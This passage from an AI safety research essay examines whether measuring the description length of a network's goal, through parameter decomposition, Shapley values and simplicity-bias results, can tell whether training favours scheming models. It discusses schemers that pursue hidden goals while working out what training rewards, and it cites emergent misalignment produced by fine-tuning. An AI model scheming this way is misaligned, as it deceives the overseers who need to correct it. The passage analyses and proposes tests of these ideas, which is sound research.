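The weight change from fine-tuning would still include more than the goal, because fine-tuning can also alter a model's tone, formatting and willingness to refuse requests. Some of these changes might affect every answer, as the goal might. The pieces of the weight change would also have to be removable in any combination while the earlier weights stayed in place, which is another form of parameter linearity that nobody has tested.

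A more serious problem arises if fine-tuning mostly activates mechanisms the network already has, as the commenter's example of deceptive characters suggests. In the four-layer model, a rank-one change to an attention matrix takes 12,288 bits at 8 bits per number, whether it activates a simple habit or an elaborate strategy learned in pretraining. The decomposition would then give the length of the change that activates the goal, while the description of the goal itself would remain in the pretrained weights.

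Another of their proposals could help detect this. Researchers could express each training update in terms of subcomponents they had already found. Each update would be a mixture of strengthening, weakening or modifying existing subcomponents and creating new ones. If a model began to pursue a new goal while its updates mainly strengthened existing subcomponents, measuring only the weight change would probably understate the goal's complexity.

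## Dividing the description between a goal and everything else

Even if a decomposition returned a clean goal component, the goal's description length would depend on how to count shared concepts. A goal can reuse concepts that the network already represents, and the bits needed to describe them could count toward the goal, toward the rest of the network, or partly toward each.

### Pointing at a concept

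Carlsmith discusses Hubinger's suggestion that a goal might contain only a "pointer" to a concept in the world model. The concept may take many parameters, while the pointer amounts to the instruction "go for that". Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, the Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. It may be a more complex concept than pleasure, but once a network has learned both, it isn't clear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure. He doubts that anyone should rely much on this picture, which assumes that the network has a slot for its goal.

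If pointers take few bits, a complex goal needs hardly more bits than a simple one, so simplicity gives schemers little advantage. Hubinger thinks a good pointer is hard to get. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, he compares the network to a duckling that has to learn to care about its mother. "The first thing I saw" is a simple pointer that usually picks out the mother, but it fails for a duckling raised by humans. A network meant to do what its developers want could similarly end up with a pointer to whatever a certain computer stores, or to whatever the person in a certain chair says. The network would then lose reward wherever the pointer departs from the trained objective, and correcting the pointer would take a long series of changes to the weights.

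On Hubinger's account, a schemer doesn't need an accurate pointer. It has a different goal and uses all its knowledge to work out what training rewards. It computes the answer in its activations while it runs, so the weights don't have to store it. He concludes that the description of an aligned goal gets longer as the trained objective gets more complex, while the shortest description of a goal that motivates scheming stays the same length.

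One reply is that an aligned network could use the same reasoning. A schemer needs some procedure for working out what its developers want, and an aligned network's goal could point to the output of that procedure instead of a fixed concept. The pointer would then become more accurate as the network learned more. An aligned goal could therefore be short, but training may not find one, and "what the developers want" may take many bits to specify.

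### One goal, three description lengths

Suppose the goal component is a rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix. Its read direction detects a concept, and its write direction passes the result to the planner. The two directions contain 1,536 numbers, which take 6,144 bits at 4 bits each.

Now suppose the receiver already has the rest of the network, including 8,192 concept directions and the direction that leads to the planner. The sender can then describe the same component in 21 bits, using 13 to specify which concept the goal uses and 8 to specify how strongly.

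If describing the rest of the network by itself takes 1,000,000 bits, describing the whole network takes 1,000,021. The goal adds 21 bits if the sender describes it after the rest, but takes 6,144 bits if the sender describes it first. In that case the rest adds 993,877 bits, because the receiver already has two of the rest's directions.

| What the sender describes first | Bits for the goal | Bits for the rest |
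|---|---|---|
| The rest | 21 | 1,000,000 |
| The goal | 6,144 | 993,877 |
| Average of the two orders | 3,082.5 | 996,938.5 |

The total is the same in every row, so the minimum description length principle gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a total among several participants. Each participant's share is the average amount it adds to the total when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. The shares always sum to the total and don't depend on any one order.

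However, the Shapley value depends on how many parts the network has been divided into. Suppose the rest consists of two components, either of which gives the receiver the directions that the goal needs. The goal then takes 6,144 bits if it comes first of the three and 21 bits otherwise, so its share falls to (6,144 + 21 + 21) / 3 = 2,062 bits. With nine such components, its share would be 633.3 bits, even though the network is the same. In parameter decomposition, the number of components depends partly on the researcher's choice of α, so the goal's Shapley value would also depend on that choice.

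These calculations also assume a boundary between the goal and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how arbitrary this boundary can be for someone who sees only an agent's behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

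For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. The reward can then be zero everywhere, so the goal takes almost no bits. Alternatively, the planner could choose the action with the highest immediate reward, while the reward function gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else. Nearly all the bits then belong to the goal. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a third description, in which the agent always does what earns it the least reward.

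Choosing the shortest description doesn't exclude these odd cases, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour itself, so their total lengths are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description people would consider reasonable is probably longer, and that finding it requires assumptions that can't be drawn from observation.

A researcher with access to the weights could look for a real boundary by editing a suspected goal component. The evidence for the boundary would come from that experiment, because minimising the total number of bits doesn't determine where the goal ends and the planner begins.

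### Shorter names for common concepts

In the example, each of the 8,192 concepts has a 13-bit name and the strength takes 8 bits, so every goal that points to a single concept takes 21 bits. If common concepts had shorter names, some goals would take fewer bits than others. As before, the best name for a concept with probability P has −log₂ P bits. Suppose one in 64 of the network's uses of a concept involves reward and one in 4,096 involves honesty. Their names then take 6 and 12 bits, so the goal of reward takes 14 bits and the goal of honesty takes 20.

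On a different collection of text, reward might account for one use in 2,048 and honesty for one in 128. The goal of reward would then take 19 bits to describe and the goal of honesty 15, so honesty would become the simpler goal even though the network's weights are the same. Researchers would therefore have to choose the text before comparing the goals.

Carlsmith considers a similar idea, in which the network keeps its concepts in a kind of database, ordered from fewest parameters to most. Pleasure might take 23 parameters and be at location 15, while wabi-sabi might take 10,000 parameters and be at location 125,355. In binary, these locations have 4 and 17 digits. He objects that someone would have to explain why a concept that is simple to represent should also be simple to point to.

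He thinks the argument for scheming works better if it considers only how easy each concept is to point to. Suppose the developers' intended goal is at location 12,634, and some goal that motivates scheming is among the first 100. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and a number up to 100 has at most 7, so pointing to the schemer's goal takes at least 7 fewer bits. The locations are invented, but the example shows why scheming is favored by the variety of goals that could motivate it, since training can use whichever of them is easiest to point to. But if concepts that are prominent in training are easier to point to, the intended goal should be easier to point to as well, because training constantly involves it.

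### Which difference matters

An argument that training favours simple goals compares whole networks that training might produce. It therefore needs the difference in total length between two networks with equal abilities and different goals. If the networks have goals A and B and are otherwise identical, with R standing for everything else, the difference is

L(R, A) − L(R, B) = L(A | R) − L(B | R)

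so the right length for each goal is the conditional one, with the rest described first.

The other ways of dividing the bits would give the wrong answer. The goals above that take 14 and 20 bits once the receiver has the rest belong to networks whose total lengths differ by 6 bits. If the sender describes the goal first, each goal takes 6,144 bits and the difference disappears. Their Shapley values are 3,079 and 3,082 bits, a difference of only 3.

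If the networks differ in other ways too, only comparisons of their total description lengths are reliable. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to reason about matters that other systems can ignore, such as when to stop cooperating, and that this might take extra parameters. A single additional rank-one piece would add 6,144 bits, about 1,000 times as many as a 6-bit saving removes. The same is true for an aligned network that needs an additional piece to correct an inaccurate pointer.

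Carlsmith expects the differences between goals to be very small compared with the whole network. He estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept from scratch. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. Leaving honesty out of the goal would then save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

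But every capable model needs the concept anyway, so he also estimates how many bits a pointer to it would take. Even if the model had 2^50 concepts, or about a million billion, 50 bits would be enough to name any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal that motivates scheming could save at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. This assumes that the aligned goal has an accurate pointer of roughly average length. If Hubinger is right about inaccurate pointers, the difference could be much larger.

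Experiments on abilities suggest that a short addition to a large network can change its behaviour a great deal. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to improve a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only 13 new numbers, stored in 26 bytes (208 bits). The model's score on a set of school-level maths problems rose from 76% to 91%.

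The 13 numbers could have such a large effect because they controlled a mixture of fixed random matrices, which rescaled and recombined the strongest directions already in the model's weights. A receiver would need the model and the random matrices to interpret them. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller changes to reach a given share of their best performance, as one would expect if larger models already had more of the ability. The 208 bits describe an improvement in maths, not a goal, but they are about a thirtieth of the 6,144 bits for the rank-one goal component above.

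The training method also mattered. The score reached only 83% with 13 numbers and supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas a reward carries information only about what matters. The number of bits a goal adds might also depend on how the network acquired it.

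### Does training favour short descriptions?

Whether a difference of 50 bits matters depends on how simplicity affects training. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that simplicity matters because it frees parameters, in which case freeing 50 out of a trillion would hardly affect the score. He understands Hubinger to mean instead that training is more likely to produce a network the simpler it is. If the probability of a network were proportional to 2^(−L), a description 10 bits shorter would make the network 1,024 times as likely, and one 50 bits shorter about a million billion times as likely, whatever the size of the rest of the network.

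Hubinger describes developers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that they have to overcome training's bias toward schemers. He thinks a modest measure such as combining several networks might be enough to overcome 10 bits, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamental change to training. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

Some evidence supports the idea that simpler networks are more likely. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, is about as likely to find a particular function as random weights that fit the data are to implement it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews research on why this might favour simplicity. Random weights implement simple functions much more often than complex ones, and the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity.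 But this bias depends on the network's settings and weakens in "chaotic" regimes, where small changes in the input have large effects.

Carlsmith suspects that one theorem behind such results, the Levin bound, may be almost empty. The theorem limits how often random weights can implement a complex function. But any function that random weights often implement has a short description for someone who already knows how the weights are distributed, so the theorem may come close to defining simple functions as the likely ones. He finds experiments more persuasive when they measure complexity independently, for instance by how far a standard compression algorithm can shorten a function's outputs. Even these experiments are about complete functions, and they don't show that training is sensitive to a difference of a few bits between two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training.

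Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, links simplicity to weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. He studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, he proves that the smallest possible total size of the weights, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂ K as K grows. The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights carry most of the information. A network that reaches this minimum would therefore have a nearly minimal description.

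This theorem is too coarse to decide between goals. If K is a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, and adding a 21-bit goal raises it by about 1. The theorem only establishes that the ratio between the two quantities approaches 1, so a discrepancy of a tenth of a percent, or 50 units, would obscure that increase. Musat also stresses that the connection holds for the best possible solution, which training may not reach. His preliminary analysis suggests that random weights drawn from common distributions don't favour short programs in the same way.

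*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) approaches the question through Bayesian learning, which considers all possible settings of the weights and gives more influence to those that fit the data. The paper derives a limit on the prediction errors of Bayesian learning, which also applies to data unlike the training data, and connects this limit to the theory of program length. The result doesn't apply directly to gradient descent because gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights.

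Other evidence suggests that the path matters. Hubinger describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the same language model many times on the same data. Some of the models generalised alike and others quite differently, which wouldn't happen if training always found the simplest solution. But he also mentions networks that suddenly switch from memorising arithmetic problems to solving them exactly, and this apparently happens regardless of what came earlier in training. He leaned slightly towards the view that the path matters little.

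Carlsmith points out an implausible consequence of that view. If training always selected the simplest goal that motivates scheming, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest, a system trained entirely on collecting gold coins could end up with that goal. He is sceptical of such predictions and notes that most accounts of scheming assume a goal with some connection to training.

A more direct test comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, who asked whether description length predicts which features a network learns to use. For a candidate model p and N training examples, they compare

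L(p) + N · D(p)

This is a two-part code, in which L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. A simple model gives the shortest total code when there is little data, but a complex model that predicts better gives a shorter one once there is enough data.

In one experiment, networks had to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. They could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. Colour was easy to use but less reliable than shape, and the watermarks could be very reliable but required the network to memorise many patterns. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the same order as the features that gave the shortest total description.

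Their formula also clarifies the dispute about pointers. If an inaccurate pointer causes an average loss of 0.001 bits per training example, and correcting it takes another rank-one piece of 6,144 bits, the correction shortens the total description once there are more than about 6.1 million examples. With enough data, a learner of this kind would use the extra bits to represent its goal accurately. The argument for scheming, however, assumes two goals that perform equally well in training. D(p) is then the same for both, so even a small difference in L(p) would determine which one is learned.

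### A test with matched networks

Researchers could test whether the description lengths of goals mean anything by training networks that differ only in their objective. In a simple version based on the maze-solving network, one network would get a reward for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the top-right corner, with the same architecture, mazes and starting weights. The researchers would place the two targets independently and check that both networks could navigate equally well. They would then decompose each network several times with different random seeds and compare the total lengths, using a code fixed beforehand.

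First, the difference in description length must be stable across repeated decompositions. In the four-layer language model, individual subcomponents matched poorly from one decomposition to another. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the subcomponents' write directions had a similarity of 0.48 across seeds, compared with 0.81 for the output directions of transcoders trained to imitate one layer at a time. But two decompositions could contain different subcomponents and still have the same total length, which is what this test would measure.

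The totals would have to agree very closely from one seed to another. If they typically varied by 1,000 bits, only 0.1% of a million-bit total, measuring a 6-bit difference to within about 3 bits would take over 200,000 decompositions of each network. It would be far more practical to start both networks from the same pretrained weights and describe only what later training changed, as Bushnaq and colleagues have proposed. The shared weights would then contribute no variation.

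Such changes can be very small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter language model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of data, with rank-one changes to only nine layers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single rank-one change can be enough, though researchers still disagree about why the misbehaviour spreads so widely. That paper pairs each harmful fine-tuning set with a harmless one of the same kind and measures abilities separately from misalignment. A comparison of goals would need similar controls, because a network that had merely become less capable might also have a shorter description.

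Since all rank-one changes to the same matrices have the same number of parameters, researchers would have to find the shortest change that still produces each objective. They could do this by training fewer and fewer parameters, as Morris and colleagues did for maths, or by rounding the parameters more coarsely until the behaviour failed. They would have to apply an equally strict standard of success to both objectives, because a goal held to an easier standard would look simpler.

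The second requirement is that the difference predicts which goal training produces. To test this, researchers would train new networks from the same pretrained weights on mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, so that both objectives earn the same reward. They would then move the cheese away from the corner and count how many networks went to each target. If training selects networks with a probability proportional to 2^(−L), it should produce a goal that is 3 bits shorter eight times as often as its rival, or in about 89 runs out of 100. If description length has no effect, the 3-bit difference should not predict which goal training produces.

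Correctly predicting the winner for one pair of objectives would be weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time. Correct predictions for ten different pairs would be much stronger evidence, because guessing would get all ten right only once in 1,024 tries. The pairs should also include some in which the longer goal involves the concept that is more prominent in training. If that goal usually won, prominence would be a better explanation than simplicity.
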